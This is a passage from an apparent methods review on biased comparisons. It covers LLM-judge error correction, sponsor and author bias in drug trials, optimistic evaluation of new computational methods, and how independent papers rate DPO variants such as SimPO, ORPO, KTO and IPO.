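$$p - \tfrac{1}{2} = (2q-1)\,\big(\theta - \tfrac{1}{2}\big)$$

so at 70% accuracy only 40% of the lead survives.

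Spangher and colleagues used 200 prompts, a number they chose for 80% power, and a judge that they measured at 70% accuracy. With a perfect judge, 200 prompts would detect a true win rate of 60% about 80% of the time. With this judge, the expected win rate is 54%, so the lead over an even split shrinks from 10 points to 4. The standard error is 3.5 points, and power falls to about 20%. Restoring it to 80% would take about 1,200 prompts, because the number needed is inversely proportional to the square of the lead, and 1/0.4² is 6.25.

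When two methods are equally good, judge errors that are equally common in both directions leave the win rate at 50%, but unequal errors make one method look better. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the example of a judge that accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. If a judge similarly credited one method with 90% of its true wins and 30% of its true losses, that method would appear to beat an equally good one 60% to 40%, and more prompts would only make the false result look more certain.

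If the team knows the error rates, it can reverse the formula:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\hat p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

If the judge is 70% accurate on both sides, an observed win rate of 54% is corrected to (0.54 − 0.3)/0.4, or 60%. This removes the bias, but dividing by 0.4 also multiplies the standard error by 2.5, so with 200 prompts the 95% interval runs from about 43% to 77%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compared several estimators on real judges, using human labels on a tenth of the data to measure the judges' errors. In some cases the uncorrected intervals never contained the true win rate, and this simple correction gave intervals too wide to be much use. Methods that made fuller use of the human labels gave narrower intervals that did contain the true value.

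Judge error is more dangerous in an equivalence trial than in a trial that looks for a difference, because it pushes the result toward a tie. Suppose the margin is 5 points around 50%. A true win rate of 60% should fail, but a judge with 70% accuracy would produce a measured win rate of about 54%, and with enough prompts the experimenters would conclude that the methods are equivalent. They can correct for the judge's errors before applying the margin. They can also include an arm that should lose clearly, such as the SFT model, and check that it does lose clearly under the judge's scoring.

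## Sponsor bias and author bias in medicine and computational science

Adding prompts, seeds and starting models reduces random error, but it can't correct an error that consistently favours one arm. *Sponsor bias* is systematic error in favour of the product of whoever pays for a study. *Author bias* is systematic error in favour of a method that a study's authors invented or build on. Either can occur without the other. A company may pay a university hospital to test its drug, even though the doctors there have no stake in it, and a doctoral student may test her own algorithm without outside funding.

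Neither bias requires fraud. Researchers can report every number correctly and still have chosen a comparison that their side was likely to win. *Publication bias*, the tendency to publish favorable results and leave out others, can also cause both. If a company runs ten sound trials of a drug and publishes only the best four, each of the four is accurate, but together they make the drug look better than it is. Author bias can arise the same way when researchers write up only the ideas that worked.

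In medicine, the interests of sponsors and authors often coincide, which makes them hard to separate. ecancer's *Financial ties between researchers and drug industry linked to positive trial results* describes a study of 195 drug trials published in 2013. Of the principal investigators, 58% had financial ties to the drug industry, such as advisory fees or stock. Their trials were more likely to have positive results, even after allowing for who funded the trial. Personal interests may therefore matter separately from funding, although companies may also prefer to hire investigators whose trials have gone well.

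### Every maker's antipsychotic wins

The best-known example of sponsor bias comes from Heres, Davis and colleagues (2006), in *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*. They collected 42 reports of trials comparing newer antipsychotics with one another. Of the 33 that had drug company funding, they excluded two without abstracts and one trial whose data the company had no part in, leaving 30 abstracts. They replaced the drugs' names with "DRUG A" and "DRUG B", hid the doses, and gave the abstracts to two physicians who didn't know who had paid for each trial.

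The physicians rated which drug each abstract favoured, on a six-point scale with no middle value. They always agreed on the direction, and they rated 27 of the 30 abstracts as favouring the sponsor's drug. If each abstract had been equally likely to favour either drug, a split this lopsided would occur less than once in 100,000. Trials of the same two drugs reached opposite conclusions when different companies paid for them.

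Two members of the team then read the full reports for choices that might have helped the sponsor. Dose was the most obvious. Studies in the mid-1990s had found that risperidone worked best at 4 to 8 mg a day, and that higher doses caused more movement problems without working better. Risperidone's maker used 2 to 6 mg in its own trials, while several competing companies allowed 10 or 12 mg. Companies competing with olanzapine's maker often capped olanzapine at 15 mg, below its most effective dose of 20 mg. The speed of dose increases also mattered, because a drug that doctors must introduce slowly has less time to work in a short trial.

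Entry criteria could favour the newer drug by admitting patients whom the older drug had already failed to help. Risperidone had been on sale for more than five years when several newer drugs went into trials against it, so those trials might have included such patients. Few reports stated whether the investigators had excluded them.

Some statistical choices were also lenient. In two trials, a new drug counted as non-inferior if it kept just over 60% of the older drug's effect. If the older drug lowered a symptom score by 20 points, a new drug that lowered it by 13 could pass. In other trials, researchers gave patients many tests of memory and attention without correcting for the number of comparisons. One research group made the correction in some of its trials but not in a similar one.

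Reports tended to describe favourable results in detail and to mention unfavourable ones in a sentence at the end or not at all. In one case, the analysis showed no significant difference when it included the last recorded scores of patients who had dropped out, so the report emphasised the patients who had stayed. Some teams also presented the same trial on several conference posters with different first authors, which could make it look like several independent trials.

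This list shows how a sponsor could gain an advantage, but not that any item on it changed a result. The two readers knew who the sponsors were and were looking for biases in the sponsors' favour. Heres and colleagues considered most of the problems subtle and did not think companies meant to mislead anyone. They also found company trials were often better run than independent ones. The nine trials without company funding had 9 to 113 patients per group, and the smaller ones could have missed quite large differences between drugs.

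### Whose money, not just industry money

Statins, which lower cholesterol, are well suited to studying sponsor bias because competing companies make similar ones. Bero, Oostvogel and colleagues (2007), in *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons*, examined 192 randomised trials that compared a statin with another drug, usually another statin. They defined the test drug as the newer statin when a trial compared two statins, and as the statin otherwise.

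Among the 95 trials that declared industry funding, the odds of a significant result in favour of the test drug were about 20 times as high when its own maker had funded the trial as when another company had. The odds of a favourable conclusion were about 35 times as high. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 20% of the trials funded by other companies significantly favoured the test drug, the odds for those trials would be 0.25. Multiplying by 20 gives odds of 5, which means 83% of the trials funded by the drug's maker would favour it. The effect is clearly large, but its size is very uncertain. The 95% interval for the first ratio runs from about 4 to 93, so the 83% in this example could be anywhere from 52% to 96%.

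Bero and colleagues would have missed sponsor bias if they had only compared industry-funded trials with all the others, because that comparison showed no clear difference in how often the test drug won. When two companies have competing products, one company's bias can cancel the other's. If ten trials paid for by company A all favour A, and ten paid for by company B all favour B, then A wins half of the industry trials, as it would if nobody were biased. A survey of alignment research could make the same mistake if it recorded only whether an industrial laboratory had run each comparison. It would also need to record whose method was in which arm.

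Bero's team offered two main explanations, unequal doses and selective publication. A separate review of 42 trials measuring how far statins lower cholesterol had found that almost all compared nonequivalent doses. Well-blinded trials were less likely to report a significant win for the test drug. More than a third of the 192 trials disclosed no funding source, but Bero's team calculated that the association would disappear only if nearly all of those had sponsors that ran counter to it.

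Surveys of many kinds of treatment find a smaller difference, partly because they usually compare industry-sponsored studies with all others. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Lundh and colleagues, combined 75 papers on drugs and medical devices. Industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to have favourable results and 1.34 times as likely to have favourable conclusions. If 60% of other studies had favourable results, about 76% of industry-sponsored studies would.

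The review also checked for the usual signs of a poorly run trial, such as predictable assignment to arms or missing follow-up data. Industry studies were no worse on these and were better at blinding. One explanation is that companies run good trials of good drugs. The other is that the checks miss the source of bias, because they mostly cover whether investigators treated the two arms properly after the trial began. A trial can pass all of them and still compare the right dose of one drug with the wrong dose of another.

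In the Cochrane results, conclusions agreed with the study's own results less often in industry studies than in others (a ratio of 0.83). This is hard to explain by good drugs alone, because a better drug should improve both the results and the conclusions, and there is no obvious reason it should make them disagree.

Head-to-head trials in medicine depend heavily on industry funding. Flacco, Manzoli and colleagues (2015), in *Head-to-head randomized trials are mostly industry sponsored*, took a random half of the randomised trials published in 2011 and kept the 319 that compared treatments directly in at least 100 people. Industry funded 182 of these trials, which enrolled 82% of the participants. Industry-funded trials therefore averaged about 1,300 participants, compared with about 375 for independent trials.

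Flacco and colleagues found that industry funding multiplied the odds of a favourable finding by 2.8, and that a non-inferiority or equivalence design multiplied them by 3.2. Of the 57 industry trials with such a design, 55 got the result the sponsor wanted. These designs are legitimate, and a company will normally run one only when it has good reason to expect a pass. But a sponsor that chooses the margin can make the test easier to pass by setting a wider one.

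More recent work shows the same pattern. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that results favoured the sponsor in 279 of 303 trials with only industry funding (92%) and in 85 of 106 with mixed funding (80%). Doctors may cite successful trials more often, so these percentages are probably higher than those for industry trials in general.

### The same drugs under different sponsors

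Companies can argue in their defence that they spend money on drugs they already believe to be better. Oostrom (2024) tested this argument in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* by looking for trials of the same drugs with different sponsors. Her main sample has 509 published double-blind trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics.

One example comes from the many trials that compared Wyeth's antidepressant Effexor with Eli Lilly's Prozac. Effexor did better in 12 of the 14 trials funded only by Wyeth, but in just one of the three with other funding. This illustrates sponsor bias but is weak evidence for it, because so few trials had other funding. If funding made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about one time in eight.

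Placebo-controlled trials of paroxetine illustrate the calculation. In trials that the drug's maker sponsored, 47% of patients on paroxetine improved substantially, compared with 31% on placebo, a lead of 16 percentage points. In trials without the maker's involvement, the figures were 25% and 23%, a lead of 2 points. The sponsorship effect for this pair is therefore 16 − 2, or 14 points. Comparing only 47% with 25% would ignore the higher rate of improvement on placebo in the sponsored trials.

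Oostrom combined all the pairs in one regression:

$$y_{ij} = \alpha + \beta\,\mathrm{Sponsor}_{ij} + \gamma X_{ij} + G_{d,p} + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $y_{ij}$ is how well arm $i$ of trial $j$ did relative to the placebo, or to the weakest arm if there was no placebo. Sponsor is 1 if the drug's maker was involved and 0 if not. $X_{ij}$ is the year of publication and the rating scale, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is everything unexplained. $G_{d,p}$ is a separate constant for each drug $d$ within each pair of drugs $p$. It absorbs the drug's true effectiveness against that rival, so β measures only how the drug's result changes when the sponsor changes.

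The estimate of β was 0.17 standard deviations. The average arm led by 0.35, so the effect of sponsorship was about half of a typical lead. A drug was 28 percentage points more likely to come first in its trial when its maker was involved. The effect was larger when both sets of trials had industry sponsors (0.25) than when one set had no sponsor (0.16), as one would expect if companies on opposite sides push results in opposite directions.

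Oostrom found that the companies do fund more effective drugs, as they argue in their defence, but that they also choose weaker comparators. Both inflate the gap between industry trials and other trials in a simple comparison, but neither can explain β, which is estimated from trials of the same drug against the same rival.

Her data allow a partial test of the mechanisms Heres's team listed. The sponsorship effect hardly changed when she compared only trials with the same minimum dose, or adjusted for trial length, enrolment and the patients' age, sex and initial severity. Differences in these features accounted for about 4% of the effect, but that estimate is very uncertain (the upper limit is 45%). Her data also omit some things an investigator can change, such as how closely staff monitored the patients.

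Publication bias probably explains more of the sponsor effect. Oostrom had results from 77 unpublished trials, and adding each of them to the sample once cut the effect by 20%. Many other trials never became public, and she estimated from a registry that about four trials had taken place for every one in her data. When she assumed that the missing trials resembled those 77, the effect fell by about 90%. That assumption is strong, because it requires counting each unpublished trial 19 times. If it is even roughly right, most of the sponsor bias in trials of these drugs came from trials going unpublished, and readers could not have found it by checking the published trials for mistakes.

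### When the numbers show no sponsor effect

Leucht, who had worked on the 2006 study of abstracts, later led a meta-analysis that found very little sponsor bias in the same class of drugs. *A Meta-Analysis of Head-to-Head Comparisons of Second-Generation Antipsychotics* (2009) pooled 78 blinded studies with 13,558 participants. Drug companies were the main sponsors of 49 of the studies. The researchers ignored the abstracts and took the same outcome from every study, the change in total score on a standard scale of schizophrenia symptoms.

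The sponsor's identity predicted the size of the difference between two drugs for only one pair, clozapine and risperidone. Removing all the company-sponsored studies didn't change the overall results. The maker of aripiprazole paid for two studies comparing it with olanzapine, and aripiprazole did worse by 5 points.

The test treated each study as a single observation, so it had little power to detect a modest effect. The team had also left out 230 open-label studies, in which patients and doctors knew who was taking what, because earlier work had shown that such studies favoured the sponsor. The result therefore applies only to blinded trials.

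Even so, it is compatible with the 27 out of 30 abstracts, because whoever writes an abstract can choose which of many measurements to emphasise, and a meta-analyst who fixes the outcome beforehand removes that choice. Oostrom's results for antipsychotics alone point in the same direction. The sponsorship effect was not statistically significant for those drugs, and most of her overall estimate came from antidepressants. However, her antipsychotic sample was small, and its estimate didn't differ significantly from the one for antidepressants.

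Animal research on statins shows the same mismatch between results and conclusions. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* found that independent studies measured larger benefits than industry-sponsored ones. But the conclusions favoured the statin in 18 of 19 industry studies, compared with 21 of 28 independent ones. With so few studies, the difference in conclusions could be due to chance.

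A large recent trial, SINO (Schizophrenia in Non-Occidental Participants), provides an independent comparison of antipsychotics. It randomly assigned 3,067 hospital patients in China to six weeks on one of seven drugs, according to Psychiatric News' *Are Antipsychotics Equally Effective for Acute Schizophrenia?* Yue and colleagues' *Efficacy and Tolerability of Seven Antipsychotic Drugs in Acutely Ill Patients* describes the trial as independent of industry, and the Psychopharmacology Institute, an educational site for prescribers, calls it the largest trial of its kind without industry funding. The people who rated symptoms didn't know which drug each patient was taking, although the trial was not double-blind.

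In SINO, olanzapine and risperidone each reduced symptoms significantly more than aripiprazole, quetiapine and ziprasidone. Five of those six differences had already appeared in the 2009 meta-analysis, mostly from company-sponsored data. The pooled measurements from the sponsored trials therefore predicted an independent trial's results fairly well, even though those trials' abstracts had contradicted one another. Neither olanzapine nor risperidone was significantly better than haloperidol or perphenazine, two much older drugs that SINO also included.

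The SINO patients were all Han Chinese, aged 18 to 45 and acutely ill, so the ranking may differ in other groups. SINO's independence from industry also doesn't guarantee that its doses were fair. Doctors could adjust each patient's dose, but they could in CATIE too, and critics still argued that the doses there had favoured one drug.

### New methods that never lose

Researchers who develop computational methods usually have no sponsor with a product to sell, but they may favor their own methods. In *A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences*, Boulesteix, Lauer and Eugster (2013) looked at supervised classification, in which a program learns from labelled examples to sort cases into categories. They screened about 5,100 articles from seven journals and found 55 that compared at least two methods on real data.

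Of these, 43 introduced a new method, and none concluded that it was worse than existing ones. Roughly a third of the 43 claimed that the new method was generally more accurate, another third claimed similar accuracy with some other advantage, such as speed, and the rest claimed only that it performed about as well as existing methods. The other 12 papers only compared existing methods, and 5 of those found no clear winner.

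A record of 43 to 0 is weaker evidence of author bias than it appears, because researchers usually drop ideas that fail, so a paper introducing a method that loses is unlikely to be written. Boulesteix and colleagues give the example of ten teams that independently try the same useless idea. Eight get disappointing results and publish nothing. One gets lucky and another keeps adjusting the method until it wins on the available data, so readers see two papers that agree the idea works.

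To separate exaggeration from progress, someone other than the inventors has to test the same methods again. Buchka, Hapfelmeier and colleagues (2021), in *On the optimistic performance evaluation of newly introduced bioinformatic methods*, looked at such tests for methods that clean up raw data from a laboratory chip that measures chemical marks at about 450,000 places in human DNA. They looked for pairs of methods that had been compared at least twice, once in the paper that introduced the newer method and again in a later paper by people who had invented neither.

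| Unit of counting | Newer method wins in introducing papers | Newer method wins in later neutral comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Whole papers | 18 of 19 (94.7%) | 49.5 of 77 (64.3%) |
| Separate experiments within papers | 136.5 of 164 (83.2%) | 408.5 of 667 (61.2%) |

Ties count as half a win. The newer methods still won more often than not in neutral comparisons, so there had been some progress, but much less than the papers that introduced them suggested. The gap is smaller in the second row partly because those papers reported some experiments that the new method lost.

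### What the paired design controls for

Each pair of methods acts as its own control, as each pair of drugs does in Oostrom's regression. If newer methods are better on average, that should raise their win rate in both columns. If authors prefer to compare their method with an old, weak baseline, the later studies use the same baseline. Neither scientific progress nor the choice of baseline can therefore explain why the win rate falls.

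The design doesn't hold the rest of the comparison fixed, because the later studies could use different data, performance measures, software versions and settings. Some graphs were ambiguous, and the single reader who interpreted them knew which papers introduced a method and expected those papers to be optimistic. The count also ignores the size of each win, and some pairs contributed many more neutral comparisons than others. Buchka and colleagues gave no confidence intervals because the comparisons overlapped too much for standard methods.

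Nor does the design separate author bias from publication bias. Suppose that all researchers are honest, that their new ideas are on average no better than existing methods, and that they publish only when the new method wins. Call the share of variation in measured leads that comes from real differences between methods ρ, with the rest coming from chance. If leads follow a normal distribution, a method that won its first comparison wins a second, equally noisy one with probability

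$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}$$

At ρ = 0.5, this is 67%. New methods would win 100% of the comparisons in introducing papers and 67% of the later ones, which is close to what Buchka's team found, even if no author favoured their own method. Readers should discount an introducing paper's results either way, but the remedies differ, because more careful experiments would not help if the cause is unpublished failures.

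There are still good reasons to think that authors favour their own methods, often without noticing. Boulesteix's and Buchka's teams both say that when a program gives a strangely bad result, authors look for the bug if the program is their own but may accept the result if it is a rival's. Suppose two methods are equally good, but each has a one-in-five chance of a hidden fault that would make it lose. Authors who fix every fault in their own method and none in the rival's will win the 20% of comparisons in which the rival's method is faulty and half of the remaining 80%, or 60% in all.

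Authors may also try several versions of their method and report the best, or keep adjusting it to the data they will later test it on. They may set a rival method's parameters badly through inexperience. They can emphasise the datasets and performance measures on which their method did well.

### Swapping the experiments

Nießl, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining the optimistic performance evaluation of newly proposed methods*, investigated which of these differences matter. They took two methods for the same task, each with a paper showing that it worked well, and tested each method with the other paper's data, rival methods and performance measures. They did this for two tasks, for four methods in total.

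One task was to sort cancer patients into groups using several types of molecular data. The papers on the two methods, PINSPlus and NEMO, used the same public collection of tumour data, but their experiments had little else in common. SNF was the only rival method in both papers, and its settings differed between them.

| Feature of the experiment | PINSPlus paper | NEMO paper |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer datasets | 34 | 10 |
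| Rival methods | 3 | 9 |
| Measure of success | Survival differences between groups | Survival differences and up to six clinical variables |
| SNF, most groups allowed | 5 | 15 |
| SNF, iterations | 10 | 30 |

Three of the four methods did worse in the other paper's experiment than in their own paper's. The researchers changed one component at a time and traced the drop mainly to the datasets. They had set the methods' parameters before looking at any results, to avoid favouring any method.

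Four methods is a small sample. If each were equally likely to do better or worse, at least three would do worse nearly a third of the time. The sample was also unusual, because most of the papers that Nießl and colleagues considered had no working public code for their results. The four they kept came from authors who were more open than most, and perhaps more careful.

Researchers often build a method for the kind of data they know and then test it on that data. The result can be correct there and fail elsewhere without any manipulation. Nießl's team therefore names differences in expertise and field of application as possible causes, alongside the authors' interest in winning. When researchers test on familiar data, the mistake is in the estimand, because they measure how well the method works on their kind of problem and readers take the result as a claim about all problems.

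### When a comparison is neutral

A *neutral comparison* is a comparison of two methods by people who invented neither and have no stake in which wins. Boulesteix's team gives three criteria for a neutral study:

- The comparison itself is the main point of the article, which does not introduce a new method.
- The authors are reasonably neutral. Someone who published one of the methods six months earlier is less neutral than a consultant who has often used several of them.
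- The authors choose the measures of performance, methods and datasets in a rational way, for example by sampling datasets from the whole range of problems that the study is about.

Buchka's team used a looser standard. They counted a paper introducing method C as neutral about A and B, since its authors had no reason to care which of those two did better. This gave them many more comparisons, but such papers fail the first criterion, and Boulesteix's team warns that their authors may give the older methods little attention. That neglect will hurt a method that works well with its default settings less than one that needs tuning.

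Neutral evaluators also tend to have less expertise, because a method's inventors usually know best how to run it, just as a drug's maker usually knows most about its dose. Heres's team suggested that a company planning a trial could ask its competitor to propose the dose and schedule for the competitor's own drug, or consult independent experts and name them in the report. The first option brings back some of the bias it is meant to remove, because each maker wants its own drug to get the most favourable dose, as the dispute over olanzapine in CATIE illustrates.

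## Who ran the comparison and who won among alignment methods

Buchka's team looked for author bias by checking whether new methods still won when people other than their inventors ran the comparison. The same check works for alignment training methods. DPO is the natural baseline, because inventors of later preference methods nearly always compare their work with it. Four of its successors, SimPO, ORPO, KTO and IPO, are old enough for other researchers to have tested them several times.

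### What the inventors reported

Meng, Xia and Chen, who introduced SimPO in 2024, reported length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 up to 6.4 points above DPO's.

Hong, Lee and Thorne compared ORPO, their single-stage method, with DPO on the HH data, using a reward model to pick the winner. ORPO won 70.9% of the time on a model with 1.3 billion parameters, but less than half the time on two smaller ones.

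KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimization) needs only single answers labelled good or bad, not pairs of answers. Ethayarajh and colleagues, who introduced it in 2024, reported that it matched or beat DPO on models from 1 to 30 billion parameters. The most striking gain was on GSM8K, where replacing DPO with KTO raised one model's score by 13.5 points.

IPO (identity preference optimization) changes the shape of DPO's loss. With $d$ as the log-ratio between the trained and reference models, it minimises

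$$\Big(d(y_w) - d(y_l) - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

DPO's loss always falls when the gap between the two answers widens, whereas IPO aims for a fixed gap, which is 5 at β = 0.1. The gap in the earlier worked example had reached 5, so IPO's loss would have been zero, while DPO's was still 0.474 and would have kept pushing the answers apart. IPO's inventors argued for it with theory and toy problems. Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Preference Optimization*, point out that the IPO paper had no real-world test, so it made no claim about language models that later results could confirm or contradict.

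### Wrong digits as bad answers

Lahlou, Abubaker and Hacid (*PORT*, 2024) compared DPO with three of these variants on mathematics. They took worked solutions from GSM8K's training set and made a bad version of each step by replacing its digits at random, so that a model learned to prefer "48/2 = 24" to "32/4 = 19". The starting model was Falcon2-11B after SFT, which solved 55.4% of the test problems. DPO raised this to 58.9% and IPO to 56.4%, while ORPO left it at 55.4% and KTO lowered it to 54.6%.

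The team wrote that the variants brought no improvement "even with extensive hyperparameter tuning for each method separately". The appendix shows that the tuning was uneven. The researchers searched over the learning rate, warm-up, optimizer, number of epochs and β for DPO, but for IPO and KTO they varied β and kept DPO's learning rate and single epoch.

ORPO had its own search over six values of λ and three learning rates. The best combination was the lowest value of each, λ = 0.001 and a learning rate of 10⁻⁸, which is 800 times smaller than DPO's. At that λ the preference term in ORPO's loss nearly vanishes, and at that learning rate a model hardly changes. ORPO's score was within a hundredth of a point of the SFT model's, a difference of less than one test problem. In effect, ORPO did best when it was barely applied. This may be true for such data, but the grid had no learning rates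 between 8 × 10⁻⁸ and 8 × 10⁻⁶ and could have missed a good setting there.

Lahlou and colleagues also chose their settings by accuracy on the GSM8K test set. This inflates every arm's score, and DPO's the most because it had the widest search. DPO leads IPO by 2.5 points, or 33 problems, in what appears to be one run of each. Elsewhere in the paper, the same DPO recipe scores 58.3%.

KTO's results on GSM8K are especially inconsistent. Its inventors found it 13.5 points ahead of DPO, Lahlou and colleagues found it 4.3 points behind, and Li found it 0.7 points ahead in a sweep of DPO variants. The inventors trained on general conversations and the other two teams on grade-school mathematics, so all three results could be correct, but none supports a general claim about KTO and arithmetic.

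### SimPO on weak data, and four methods on product reviews

The one-point deficit that Geng and colleagues found for SimPO is harder to attribute to poor tuning. Their main recipe uses DPO, but they tried SimPO with 32 combinations of two dataset sizes, four learning rates and four pairs of β and γ close to those its inventors had tried. SimPO still scored lower on seven of the 11 benchmarks.

SimPO trailed by a total of 11 points across the 11 benchmarks, and 7.7 of those points came from AlpacaEval 2, where its inventors had reported their 6.4-point gain. On the other ten, it trailed by an average of only a third of a point. The training data may explain part of the reversal. SimPO averages over tokens, which is supposed to stop a model from learning to write longer answers. In Geng's data, the preferred answers were shorter than the rejected ones, at 709 tokens against 777 on average,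 so there may have been little for SimPO to correct.

Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization*, compared DPO with several variants on writing Amazon reviews in the style of a particular user. They used three scores to measure how much the generated text overlapped with the user's real review in each of two product categories. DPO beat IPO and ORPO on all six scores and KTO on four. KTO was very slightly ahead on the other two.

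This was a preliminary experiment to choose a method for the rest of the project, and the paper reports no tuning of the variants. IPO's word overlap on music reviews was less than half of DPO's (0.161 against 0.371), which looks like the result of poorly chosen hyperparameters. The paper also credits a fifth method, CPO, to a 2017 article about a different algorithm with the same initials. This error doesn't affect the numbers, but it suggests that the team wasn't focused on the variants.

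### Counting the wins

The table gives one result for each variant in each later paper. A win means a higher score, whether or not the difference was statistically significant. For papers with several models or measures, the table uses the average. For Li, it uses the 1.5B model, and for Gorbatovski's team, it uses the length-controlled AlpacaEval score and the published form of ORPO.

| Variant | Inventors' result against DPO | Later papers with the variant ahead | Later papers with DPO ahead |
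|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | Ahead by up to 6.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 | Gorbatovski and colleagues; *ξ-DPO* | Geng and colleagues; Li |
| ORPO | Ahead on the largest model, with a 70.9% win rate | Li | Lahlou and colleagues; Gorbatovski and colleagues; Jin and colleagues; *ξ-DPO* |
| KTO | Ahead by 13.5 points on GSM8K | Li | Lahlou and colleagues; Jin and colleagues; *ξ-DPO* |
| IPO | No test on a language model | Gorbatovski and colleagues; Li | Lahlou and colleagues; Hu and colleagues; Jin and colleagues; *ξ-DPO* |
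| Total | Variant ahead in 3 of 3 | 6 of 19 | 13 of 19 |

Excluding IPO, which has no result from its inventors to compare with later ones, the variants won all three comparisons in the papers that introduced them and 4 of 13 afterwards. Buchka's team also found a drop, but a smaller one.

The evidence is still thin, with only three usable pairs of methods and a convenience sample of seven later papers. The tasks range from arithmetic to product reviews and the models from 1.5 to 11 billion parameters, so a variant may lose a later comparison because the task changed, not because its inventors exaggerated. Results within a paper also share one DPO arm, so if that arm scored well by chance, every variant in the paper could lose to it.

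Some of the entries are also open to dispute. Gorbatovski's team found that ORPO lost as published but beat DPO by 1.4 points after they split it into two stages and tuned β. Counting that version would move one result to the other column. Lahlou and colleagues cite a benchmark study by Saeidi, Verma and Baral as showing that DPO still outperforms its variants on a variety of tasks. The table leaves that study out because a one-sentence summary can't be scored pair by pair.

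### The method a team builds on

None of these teams invented any of the methods in the table, so all seven papers are neutral by the looser standard of Buchka's team. But Lahlou's, Geng's and Jin's teams used DPO in their own recipes, and they supplied seven of the 19 results. DPO won all seven of those, and it won six and lost six of the other 12.

*ξ-DPO* also fits this pattern. It introduces a modification of SimPO, and in its results SimPO is the only one of the four variants that outperforms DPO.

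One explanation is that people take more care with the method they depend on, and the uneven search in *PORT* is consistent with this. Another is that a team tries several methods, finds that DPO works best on its problem, and builds on DPO for that reason, as Jin and colleagues describe doing. Geng's grid for SimPO also makes carelessness unlikely in that case. With three papers on one side and four on the other, the counts can't show which explanation is right. A reader who wants a neutral comparison should still check which method the authors use in the rest of the paper, as well as whether they invented it.

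### How newer papers treat their baselines

Hu and colleagues, some of them at Amazon, introduced a family of losses called EXPO in 2025. Much of their case is mathematical. They prove that a broad class of losses, including those of DPO and IPO, can't improve a model where it is weak while leaving it unchanged where it is already ideal. They also adapted a toy test from the IPO paper, with three possible answers that people prefer in the proportions 60, 30 and 10. With a very weak pull towards the reference model, DPO and IPO both put all their probability on the most popular answer, whereas EXPO recovered the 60/30/10 split. Bad tuning can't explain that result. But Hu and colleagues define success as recovering the split, and someone who wants a model to give the best answer every time might prefer DPO's result.

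The tests on real data depend much more on how the researchers ran the baselines. On the HH data, each competing method had one fixed setting, and every method used the same learning rate. For one version of EXPO, the researchers tried at least two values of its main setting and found little difference. They did not tune the extra hyperparameters in SimPO and KTO, so these were not the advantage the researchers say they were.

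For AlpacaEval 2, Hu and colleagues sensibly took their DPO and IPO settings from the SimPO paper. But limited computing power led them to use a different batch size, and the best learning rate often changes with batch size. They also started from the SimPO team's own SFT model but didn't include SimPO in their results. SimPO scored 22.0% in that setting according to its inventors, while EXPO scored 20.3%. These figures aren't strictly comparable, as Hu and colleagues say of their results in general, but they would have been if Hu and colleagues had run SimPO themselves.

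*ξ-DPO*, from 2026, compares its method with eight others on four starting models, and its authors say it beat the best SimPO results that careful tuning had produced. It isn't clear how many of the rival scores are new, but missing scores suggest that at least some came from earlier papers. AlphaDPO, the strongest rival, has no MT-Bench score on any of the four models, and most of the other rivals have none on Gemma 2.

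Baseline scores can differ considerably between papers. On Mistral 7B Instruct, SimPO's inventors reported 26.8% for DPO and 32.1% for SimPO, while *ξ-DPO* lists 20.3% and 30.2%. SimPO's lead grew from 5.3 to 9.9 points, mainly because DPO's score was much lower.

The new method has one setting, ξ, which fixes how far apart the two answers in a pair should be. The paper sets ξ to a high percentile of the gaps between answers before training, the 95th for some datasets and the 99.9th for others. It tests this rule against two lower percentiles on each of two models. In both cases the published choice scored best of the three on AlpacaEval 2, which was also the main outcome. On Mistral, the lowest-scoring choice would have cut the lead over AlphaDPO from 0.9 points to 0.1. The method is clearly not very sensitive to ξ, but its lead over AlphaDPO is so small that a slightly unlucky choice could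 nearly erase it.

The choice of outcome matters even more in both papers, as the raw and length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 show.

| Starting model | New method | Lead over DPO, raw (points) | Lead over DPO, length-controlled (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Base | EXPO | 0.0 | 3.6 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | ξ-DPO | 1.0 | 6.9 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, newer data | ξ-DPO | −0.3 | 5.6 |
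| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | ξ-DPO | 0.6 | 5.0 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | ξ-DPO | 18.6 | 12.9 |

On four of the five models, the new method and DPO were nearly tied before the correction for length. The corrected score is probably the better measure, but the near-ties mean that these gains are mostly in how much the models achieve for a given length, and their size depends heavily on which score is used. *ξ-DPO* reports a similar split for SimPO, which beats DPO on all four models after the correction but on only one before it.

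The main experiment by Jin and colleagues had a different problem. It tested their new method of selecting preference pairs for DPO, which uses ROUGE, a measure of overlap with the user's real text. ROUGE was also one of the main outcomes. The ordinary DPO baseline always preferred the user's real text to a random answer from the base model, so it didn't use ROUGE to select pairs. Some of the new method's lead may therefore come from training on a measure that was also used in the test. A fairer comparator would have been another selection rule that used ROUGE, such as pairing the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers.

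### When a developer tests its own method

Academic teams at least compare one loss with another, while companies that develop frontier models more often compare a new method with nothing or with a different model.

OpenAI's deliberative alignment, for example, teaches a model the text of its safety rules and trains it to reason about them before answering. When OpenAI introduced the method in December 2024, the main results compared o1, which had this training, with GPT-4o and with models from Anthropic and Google. Those models differed from o1 in size, data, reasoning ability and safety training. OpenAI also trained versions with parts of the method removed. Comparisons with these versions come closer to a trial of the method, but they test whether its parts are useful, not whether a rival method would have done better with the same rules.

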